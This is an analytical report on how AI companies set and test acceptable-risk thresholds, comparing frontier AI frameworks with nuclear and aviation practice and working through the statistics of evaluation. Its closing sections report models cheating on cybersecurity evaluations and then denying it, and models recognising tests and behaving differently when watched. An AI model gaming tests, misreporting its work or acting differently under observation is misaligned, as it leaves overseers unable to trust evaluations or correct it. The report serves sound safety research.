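Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, so their effective computing power grows 9-fold. Doubled progress would therefore be 81-fold growth in a single year. Growth of 18-fold, twice the usual multiple, would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, because log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3.

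Anthropic (2026) added this clarification in April, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress.

Both numbers measure how capable AI has become at research, and neither is a level of harm. Crossing the threshold leads to further duties, such as outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, but doesn't by itself make the risk unacceptable.

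### Two pass marks and their removal

xAI (2025) promised "quantitative thresholds" in a framework published that August. The version that xAI (2025) issued in December set two conditions for deployment. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

The restricted questions came from an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test also included harmless questions, but xAI set no pass mark for those, so a system that refused everything would have passed.

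A rate per question is also a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who can ask again in different words. Suppose a system answers 4% of restricted questions, which is within the limit, and each rephrased attempt has an independent 4% chance of success. After 17 attempts, the attacker has about an even chance of having received an answer (1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5). Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban someone who keeps trying, so the true figure could be much lower, or higher if one successful trick works on every question. The pass mark doesn't account for these differences, or for whether an answer would barely help an attacker or remove the main obstacle.

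The pass mark did not cover other kinds of misuse either. In April 2026, while the pass mark was still in force, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model complied with no more than 2% of harmful requests in chat, even when users tried to get around its safeguards. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using tools, the model failed 30% of the time. xAI had set no limit for AgentHarm, so this result broke no rule. It also had no pass mark for cyberattacks, having concluded in its December framework that its models were still less capable than human professionals.

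MASK tests honesty separately from accuracy, so a model that says something false but believes it does not count as dishonest. The tester asks the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to lie and compares the two answers. Under xAI's rule, a model that lied in 49% of these tests could still pass.

This was xAI's only numerical condition for loss of control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. Lying to a user under pressure is very different from hiding a plan from developers, and a limit of one half would be lax even if the two were closely related. xAI had a reason to measure honesty, since a model that deceives people is harder to control, but it acknowledged that a model may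 behave differently if it recognises a test.

The company also applied the limit loosely. It played down a coding model's MASK results, arguing that few people would use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the written rule made no exception based on how people would use a model.

xAI (2026) dropped both pass marks in the framework it put into effect on 30 June. The new framework applies unspecified "acceptance criteria", with a margin of security, to each risk and to the overall risk. One sentence about reviewing "risk tiers" matches OpenAI's May framework almost word for word, but xAI lists no tiers. The old rules were weak, but anyone with the test results could check whether a model had met them, which isn't possible with the new ones. The company has since changed its name, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) identifies it as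 SpaceXAI LLC.

### What the law requires

The new wording reflects European law. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. For the main risks, these criteria are measurable tiers based on what a model can do. Signatories must include a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments and safeguards, and they may proceed with a model only if they judge each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

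The Code leaves each company to choose and justify its own acceptable level of risk. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the document it keeps for this purpose, so the full document may be more specific about the limits.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. xAI quotes the law's definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

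- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

OpenAI's summary of the harm mentions only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. The single-incident condition excludes some large harms. For example, if a model carried out a thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but each theft would be far below the limit.

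The law specifies a size of harm but no maximum probability, so a developer can comply without stating what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Companies also define "catastrophic" very differently. Anthropic's policy uses the word only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the stability of global systems, and the company addresses California's definition in a separate document.

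### Judgement instead of numbers

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, although xAI's pass marks were already public. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% overall by adopting the best practices found across the twelve frameworks.

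These scores measure what companies wrote, so a low score doesn't show that a company took large risks. The method also favours numerical limits by design, so a company that leaves them out because it considers them premature will lose marks.

Much of the policy text has also changed since then. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison from the same month, lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google's, and xAI's original framework. The companies have since replaced all three. Someone who scored the current texts would probably find more tiers and margins but no more numerical limits on harm.

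More recent grades cover much more than acceptance rules. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. It gave OpenAI the highest grade for risk assessment, citing OpenAI's broader set of tests and work with external testers. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and was one of three companies to receive a failing grade.

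The companies defend their use of judgement mainly on the grounds that the science is immature. Google says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out processes that can incorporate better methods as they mature.

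Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy included a safety margin meant to allow a sixfold increase in scale between a model that passed its tests and one that might be dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods. In February 2026, it concluded that a new model had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but called the assessments needed to rule this out "more subjective than we would like".

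A numerical limit can also reassure people wrongly, as the MASK limit did. If companies had to publish limits, they might choose the ones that are easiest to measure and meet.

But a company can decide how much risk it would accept even when the science is too immature to measure that risk accurately. A passenger can decide to accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per flight without knowing how to calculate that chance for any airline. OpenAI already estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. To call any of those estimates acceptable, its staff must compare it with some standard, even an unwritten one.

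Immature science doesn't easily explain why xAI dropped its limit of 1 in 20 either, since checking it required only counting answers. xAI may have had good reasons to abandon a crude test, but its new framework doesn't give any. An unwritten standard can also loosen from one release to the next without anyone outside the company being able to tell, and perhaps without anyone inside noticing.

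## Where could a number for acceptable risk come from?

Nuclear and aviation regulators publish a maximum frequency for a stated harm, which AI companies do not. The regulators usually chose this number by comparing the risk with others that people already live with, and they had methods for estimating whether a plant or an aircraft met it.

Nuclear regulators once relied on judgement too. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials approved early reactors without quantifying the risk they were accepting, and had no method for doing so until 1975. In 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's advisory committee recommended numerical safety goals. It conceded that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought that numbers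 would provide a standard to guide that judgement.

The committee compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same amount of electricity, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant and a goal of fewer than two.

The goals the NRC eventually adopted also rest on comparison. Under these goals, an average person living near a plant should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that is at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the reactor should add at most one death per 2 million people each year.

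### Limits, and the duty to go below them

Britain uses two risk thresholds. A risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, and a risk below the lower one is broadly acceptable. The nuclear figures here come from a draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, on which the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation consulted in 2026. The aviation figure comes from 1988 guidance by the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Koessler and colleagues cite.

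| Harm | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given worker (UK nuclear) | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Death of a given member of the public (UK nuclear) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Radiation accident killing 100 or more people (UK, per site) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing (US aviation) | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | – |

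A risk between the two British lines is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable". This means the operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The duty comes from a 1974 law that, as ONR explains, protects employees and everyone else.

*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for sites with major chemical hazards and has since withdrawn, shows how to compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit. It values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. Suppose a safeguard costs £200,000 and lowers the chance of a death by 1 in 1,000 a year for 20 years. It prevents 0.02 deaths on average, a benefit of £33,000, so it costs about six times its benefit.

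Whether the operator must buy it depends on how close the existing risk is to the upper line. Just above the broadly acceptable level, HSE would expect a company to spend little more than the benefit is worth. Near the upper line, it might expect ten times as much, although HSE admitted that it was unclear how this factor should rise between the two levels. The factor multiplied by £1.65 million works as a safety weight in pounds per death, so Britain combines a limit on risk with a weight that grows as the risk approaches that limit.

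Even the upper line is not a strict limit, because ONR's bands guide its inspectors and have no legal force. An old plant whose risk exceeds the line may keep running for a time if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk.

### Why engineers can use such small numbers

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead estimate how often a rare disaster will happen from the rates of failures that are common enough to count. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

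That calculation requires failure records for the parts, a known mechanism that links their failure to the disaster, and parts that fail independently. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because an earthquake could disable both systems at once, and a saboteur could do so deliberately. Partly because of earthquakes and sabotage, the NRC's advisory committee doubted in 1980 that anyone could show with great confidence that a reactor core would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melted core would release a large amount of radiation, so that safety would not depend on preventing every accident.

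The main hazard in AI misuse is an intelligent attacker. A trick that beats one filter may well beat the next, so multiplying the two filters' failure rates could greatly understate the chance that both fail.

### Choosing a level for AI

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Other regulators looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and a few did a systematic cost–benefit analysis.

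Many regulators already use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year, which makes it appealing to copy. But that limit suits hazards that threaten few people. It allows one death a century among 10,000 people living near a plant, but 8,000 deaths a year among the 8 billion people whom a widely available AI system might affect.

A limit on large accidents would suit AI better, but regulators disagree about where to set it. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. A company that wanted to copy an official number could choose almost any level within that range.

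Everyday risks are a poor guide for a different reason. Drivers accept danger in return for getting somewhere, but a pandemic started with an AI model's help would kill people who had never used the model.

Cost–benefit analysis would count the gains explicitly, but its result can hide who gets them. Suppose a release would bring its users £10 billion in benefits and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which comes to £1.65 billion at HSE's 2008 value for preventing a death. The release easily passes a plain cost–benefit test. It still passes if each death is given five times the weight, but fails at ten times. None of these results shows that the gains go to the users and the company while everyone bears the risk.

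A fixed limit protects those bystanders whatever the release is worth to others. The risk in this example is a hundred times ONR's upper line for accidents that kill 100 or more people. However, a fixed limit also leaves some people worse off, such as patients who would have benefited from medical research that the model made possible. Their loss is hard to estimate. Maritime regulators have used company revenues to measure an industry's benefits, but Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not capture fundamental scientific advances.

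Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, and would weigh benefits only against lesser risks. Koessler and colleagues would count benefits when setting a limit but acknowledge the common advice to ignore benefits once a risk exceeds that limit. These positions are closer than they sound, because someone still has to decide which risks are intolerable, and it would be odd to decide that without considering what benefits society would give up.

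The public could help set the number. Britain's risk bands began with a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE records his view that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". For AI, Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. That result doesn't help determine what the thresholds should be. Anyone who surveyed the public for a number would have to describe the benefits and who would receive them, because people's tolerance of a risk depends on both.

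### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Engineers can't tell what to build from a tolerance such as "one attack in 1,000 years". In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose turning it into two measurable thresholds. The first is set on a key risk indicator, a measure of danger such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. The second is set on a key control indicator, a measure of how strong the safeguards are. Once a model reaches the first threshold, its safeguards must reach the second, or development must pause until they do.

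Suppose that people make ten attempts a year to carry out some attack with a model's help, and that each would have a 1% chance of success if the model had no safeguards. That gives 0.1 expected successes a year. If the tolerance is 0.001 a year, safeguards must cut the number by a factor of 100, so they have to stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. In general:

share to stop = 1 − tolerance / (attempts × chance of success)

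| Attempts a year | Chance of success without safeguards | Expected successes a year | Share safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 99% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 99.99% |

An attempt here means a person's whole effort, however many questions they ask, so the share of attempts to stop is not a refusal rate per question.

The same formula can set a capability threshold. If the best available safeguards stop only 95% of ten attempts a year, the risk stays within the tolerance only if the chance of success without safeguards is at most 0.2%. Developers must then find the test score that corresponds to 0.2% and treat it as the stopping point. Campos and colleagues expect the calculation to usually run in this direction, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks.

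Converting a test score into a chance of success is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds. The experts might, for instance, identify a hacking task and estimate that a model able to do it would raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Success on the task would then correspond to a stated increase in real-world risk, although that figure would be only as reliable as the experts' estimates.

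Koessler and colleagues also want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but only as one consideration among several, because risk is harder to estimate than capability. A company with good reason to distrust a risk estimate might keep a capability threshold even if the estimate cast doubt on that threshold.

### When estimates differ by orders of magnitude

In the example, suppose experts can say only that there will be between one and 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% to 10% chance of success. The expected number of successes without safeguards is then between 0.001 and 10 a year. The model meets the tolerance without safeguards at the low end of that range, but at the high end safeguards must stop 99.99% of attempts.

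Using the middle estimate, 0.1, does not solve the problem. If 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 are equally likely to be right, their average is about 2.2, and nearly all of that comes from the highest figure. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts would leave an average of 0.022 successes a year, 22 times the tolerance. To meet the tolerance on average, safeguards would have to stop about 99.96%. Safeguards therefore need to be stronger when the estimates are uncertain, even if the middle estimate stays the same.

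Ranges this wide are plausible for AI. Koessler and colleagues note that past incidents provide little data, and that companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on potential attackers. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce only "a very broad plausible range". They see promise in a workbook that adapts the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment to AI, but were not ready to recommend any such method as sufficient by itself. A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers and researchers had still made comparatively little use of established risk analysis for the most advanced AI.

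Raman and colleagues suggest comparing the limit with the top of the range to handle uncertainty in measurements of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. ONR instead compares its bands with best estimates, because the bands came from real industrial data and a pessimistic estimate would make the comparison unfair. AI has no such record, which favours caution. But if the top of the range is a guess, the result depends mostly on how pessimistic the guesser was.

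A precise limit can also encourage companies to produce low estimates. With ranges this wide, a company could reach almost any estimate without lying. Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators check the estimates, or that companies assign different steps to different assessors. One might estimate how likely an attacker is to obtain a pathogen and another how likely the attacker is to release it, so that neither can easily control the overall estimate.

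Some harms will be missing from the calculation. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long documents. Analysts who had considered only what a model learned in training would have missed the help it could give after reading technical papers supplied by the user. A stricter number for the listed scenarios does not protect against unlisted ones. The NRC committee's idea of limiting the damage after a failure is more useful for those. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it when an unexpected danger appears, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

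### The estimate inside a qualitative rule

Defenders of numbers reply that a company without them still relies on an estimate. If it expects ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and releases a model whose safeguards stop 90% of them, it has accepted an average of one success every 100 years. If it expects only one attempt a year, it has accepted one every 1,000 years. When the company says only that its safeguards are sufficient, outsiders can't tell whether they disagree with it about the facts or about how much risk is tolerable.

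The reply is strong but incomplete, because some qualitative rules need no estimate of the total risk. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates are, and an operator can often see that a cheap safeguard is worth having without knowing the exact danger. Following such rules can make a model safer without establishing that it is safe enough. If the best available practice stops only 90% of attempts, someone still has to decide whether to release the model.

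A company could make that decision visible, without claiming more precision than it has, by publishing its tolerance together with a range for its estimate. For example, it could write that it accepts one success in 1,000 years and believes the true figure is between one in 100 years and one in 100,000 years. Readers would then see that the company might be exceeding its own limit.

### Adding up risks and models

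Separate limits for each kind of risk can allow a total risk several times higher than any one limit. US regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch to 30 in a million each, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, roughly their sum. An AI company that allowed a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from each of biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and loss of control would accept a total yearly chance of about 4 in 1,000.

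The risks allowed for each model add up in the same way. If 50 models each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is nearly 5%.

For misuse, simple addition can be wrong because attackers choose between models. Suppose ten attackers a year can use either a model whose safeguards stop 99% of attempts or an equally capable one whose safeguards stop 90%. If they all choose the model with weaker safeguards, the expected number of successes is 1 a year, and improving the other model's safeguards doesn't reduce it.

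Limits on marginal risk could lead a company to conclude that its own model adds no risk as long as a weaker one exists, an argument Raman and colleagues call a slippery slope. If each of 20 successive releases adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster, every one can pass a limit of 1 in 1,000 while the total rises to about 2%. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

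Only a limit on total risk avoids this, and no single company can set or enforce one. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI, and propose that regulators set it through a democratic process. Some authority would also have to divide the total among developers, much as governments divide a cap on emissions.

Decisions about acceptable risk in nuclear power remain political even with decades of data. In Britain, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) concluded that the government, not individual regulators, must define how much risk is tolerable. The government agreed to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and to appoint an expert panel on the risk bands, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory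 overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September 2026.

The United States is reconsidering its rules too. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to stop requiring that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", its version of the British duty (Mondaq, *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework*, 2026). The president had ordered it to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC declined to rely on fixed limits alone because the evidence did not support any dose below which radiation is categorically safe.

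## What can testing show about whether a threshold is met?

Suppose a developer requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous questions, the limit xAI once used, and the model refuses all 20 questions in a test. A model that answers 1 in 10 dangerous questions would still refuse all 20 about 12% of the time, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the model meets the limit. The developer can calculate how many more questions it needs, but the calculation holds only if the test questions resemble those users will ask and the model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

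### How many clean tests a limit requires

If a model fails each test independently with probability p, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. At any higher failure rate, the n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

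| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A test that allows no failures will often reject a model that is well within the limit. If the limit is 1 failure in 20, a model that fails 1 time in 100 passes a 59-question test of this kind only 55% of the time. It passes a 181-question test that allows up to four failures 96% of the time, and a model at the limit is no more likely to pass this longer test than the shorter one. The developer must fix the number of questions and the number of failures allowed in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding questions until the model passed.

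At a failure rate of 1 in a million, a billion requests would produce about 1,000 failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. To show from testing alone that a billion requests would produce less than one failure on average, a developer would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

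### What breaks the calculation, and what repairs it

Test questions often resemble one another, which reduces how much a large test can show. Suppose 30,000 prompts are really 300 scenarios, each reworded 100 times. If all the rewordings of a scenario succeed or fail together, the developer has only 300 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Usually the results are only partly correlated. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rewordings per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 prompts count as about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 900. Because ρ can't be estimated from a test with no failures, the safest approach is to use the number of scenarios as the sample size and write more scenarios.

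Users who adapt their questions cause a worse problem, because the bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions, and an attacker looks for ones that work. If one phrasing in 100,000 reliably gets past the safeguards, a test of 1,000 random phrasings has about a 1% chance of including it. Once somebody finds it and posts it online, every attacker can use it.

The developer can instead count a team's whole attack attempt as one test. If 20 independent teams of skilled attackers each spend a week on the model and all of them fail, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 14% of similar teams would succeed in a week. That figure is much higher than 1 in 10,000, but it describes whole attempts, which is what a limit on successful attacks requires. The result goes out of date when attackers learn new methods, so the developer has to repeat the exercise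 after release.

Companies also test one version of a model after another. A version that fails 1 time in 20 on average has about a 5% chance of passing 59 tests in a row. If a company tries 20 such versions, each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes all 59 is about 63%. The usual correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the versions. With 20 versions, each gets 0.25% and needs 117 passes in a row, only about twice as many as 59. A company that doesn't know how many versions it will try can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The first then needs 72 passes in a row, and each later version needs about 14 more than the one before.

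The same thing happens when engineers use the same data to choose a safety weight or a filter's cut-off and to certify it. Suppose they try 20 settings, all with a true failure rate of 2%, on 200 questions each. If the settings fail on different questions, the best one will probably show at most one failure, an apparent rate of 0.5% or less.

Some tuning is less harmful. If engineers set the cut-off of one fixed filter just low enough to catch all 59 harmful answers in a random sample, they can still be 95% confident that it will miss fewer than 1 in 20 harmful answers. The problem arises when they choose among many filters or weights. The standard fix is to set aside a fresh test set and use it once. Chittepu and colleagues do this, and also make their training margin wider than a single check would need, because repeated checks on the same data lead to overconfidence.

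A limit on average harm needs a different bound, and rare disasters can make that bound too low or too loose to be useful. Suppose a system causes 1,000 units of harm in one run in 1,000 and none otherwise, so its average is 1. A test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no disaster. If it contains none, the common formula based on Student's t-test, which Chittepu and colleagues use, would put the upper bound at zero, because it estimates uncertainty from the spread of the results. Chittepu and colleagues also give an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the largest possible harm instead of the observed spread. It would put the bound at about 39, which is valid but far too loose to certify anything.

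### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

A developer can learn more from each query by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that a given query produces a dangerous answer by asking it many times or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. A query that the model refuses every time in ordinary testing may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer. These chances add up, so if 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the probability of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

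Jones and colleagues focus their forecasts on the riskiest queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, which is a factor of 0.75. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 for 10,000 and about 3.4 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then produce the dangerous answer about once in 2,400 tries. In practice, the researchers fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

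The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

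The average error over the wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities, for which being off by a factor of 1,000 makes little practical difference. Still, a developer that needs to know whether a risk is above or below 1 in 1,000 should want a wide margin around such a forecast.

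The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests requires six. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source and did not include attackers who adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such forecasts can be wrong when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If a model's results on common inputs reveal little about its results on rare ones, no forecasting method can predict the rare results from the common ones. The paper therefore proposes changing the model through training that repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small part and a large part, and measures how well results on the small part forecast the worst results on the large one.

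### From a test score to an ability

Capability thresholds add another step, because a test measures performance on chosen tasks, while the threshold describes what people could do with the model in the world. To draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation, testers give it tools, better instructions and more attempts, and its score usually rises. For example, a model that solves a hacking task on 10% of tries has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries. The 88% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked.

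A test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability. To conclude that the model has not reached a threshold, testers need an upper bound, which a safety margin provides.

Suppose experts judge that the dangerous ability corresponds to a score of 80. The test's sampling error has a standard deviation of 3 points. Past models gained 8 points on average from tools and techniques that people invented after the first test, with a standard deviation of 5. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8, and a one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 times that, or 9.6. The developer can therefore rule out the threshold only if the model scores no higher than 80 − 8 − 9.6, or about 62. The developer could use 62 as an alert level, and lower it further if it expects the model to improve before the next assessment.

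The weakest inputs to this calculation are the gain of 8 points and its spread, which come from a short record of earlier models. One new technique could produce a larger gain than any in that record. The score of 80 is also a judgement. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It holds that some tests can help to rule a threshold out, but that a high score does not prove the model has reached it. For example, a novice who wants to make a pathogen needs laboratory skill as well as correct answers.

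A test result is hard to interpret unless the score that would meet the threshold was fixed in advance. Anthropic had teams plan biological projects with Claude Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for plans made with an earlier model. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it.

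Scores can also overstate ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put five of them through 475 cybersecurity runs each. All five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or probing the test software, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When researchers asked the models about it, they acknowledged cheating less than half the time. Testers therefore have to check how a model solved a task before they count it as solved.

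### When a model suspects a test

All the calculations so far depend on a model behaving in use as it did in the test. Many models now recognise tests, often because a simulated tool gives inconsistent replies or an obstacle looks planted. In 96% of episodes in one AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

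That figure alone doesn't show that the test was misleading. A model may consider the possibility and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. If its failure rate depends only on whether it suspects a test, then:

failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (share of unsuspecting runs in use − share in tests) × (failure rate when unsuspecting − failure rate when suspecting)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs and 10% of real ones, and that it fails 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate would be about 0.3% in tests and 4.5% in real use, or about fifteen times as high in real use. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.3% more precisely.

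The developer could look only at runs in which the model suspected nothing. That would leave 40 of 1,000 test runs. If all 40 were clean, the upper bound would be about 7%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 clean runs. This approach also assumes that the model writes down its suspicions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor models are weakening.

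Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned the possibility of being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

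The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models respected the warning in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but in only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models are too few to establish a general pattern.

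OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. A test like this can therefore help a developer choose between two models even if its results are inaccurate for both. But to tell whether a threshold is met, the developer has to know the level of risk, not just which model has less of it.

To interpret test results, evaluators need to know both how often a model suspects a test and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. Anthropic had investigators examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, and in 43% of the transcripts a judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.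 Without that estimate, good results could reflect either improved training or awareness of the test. Anthropic and AISI already disagree about which of these explains newer models' better behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

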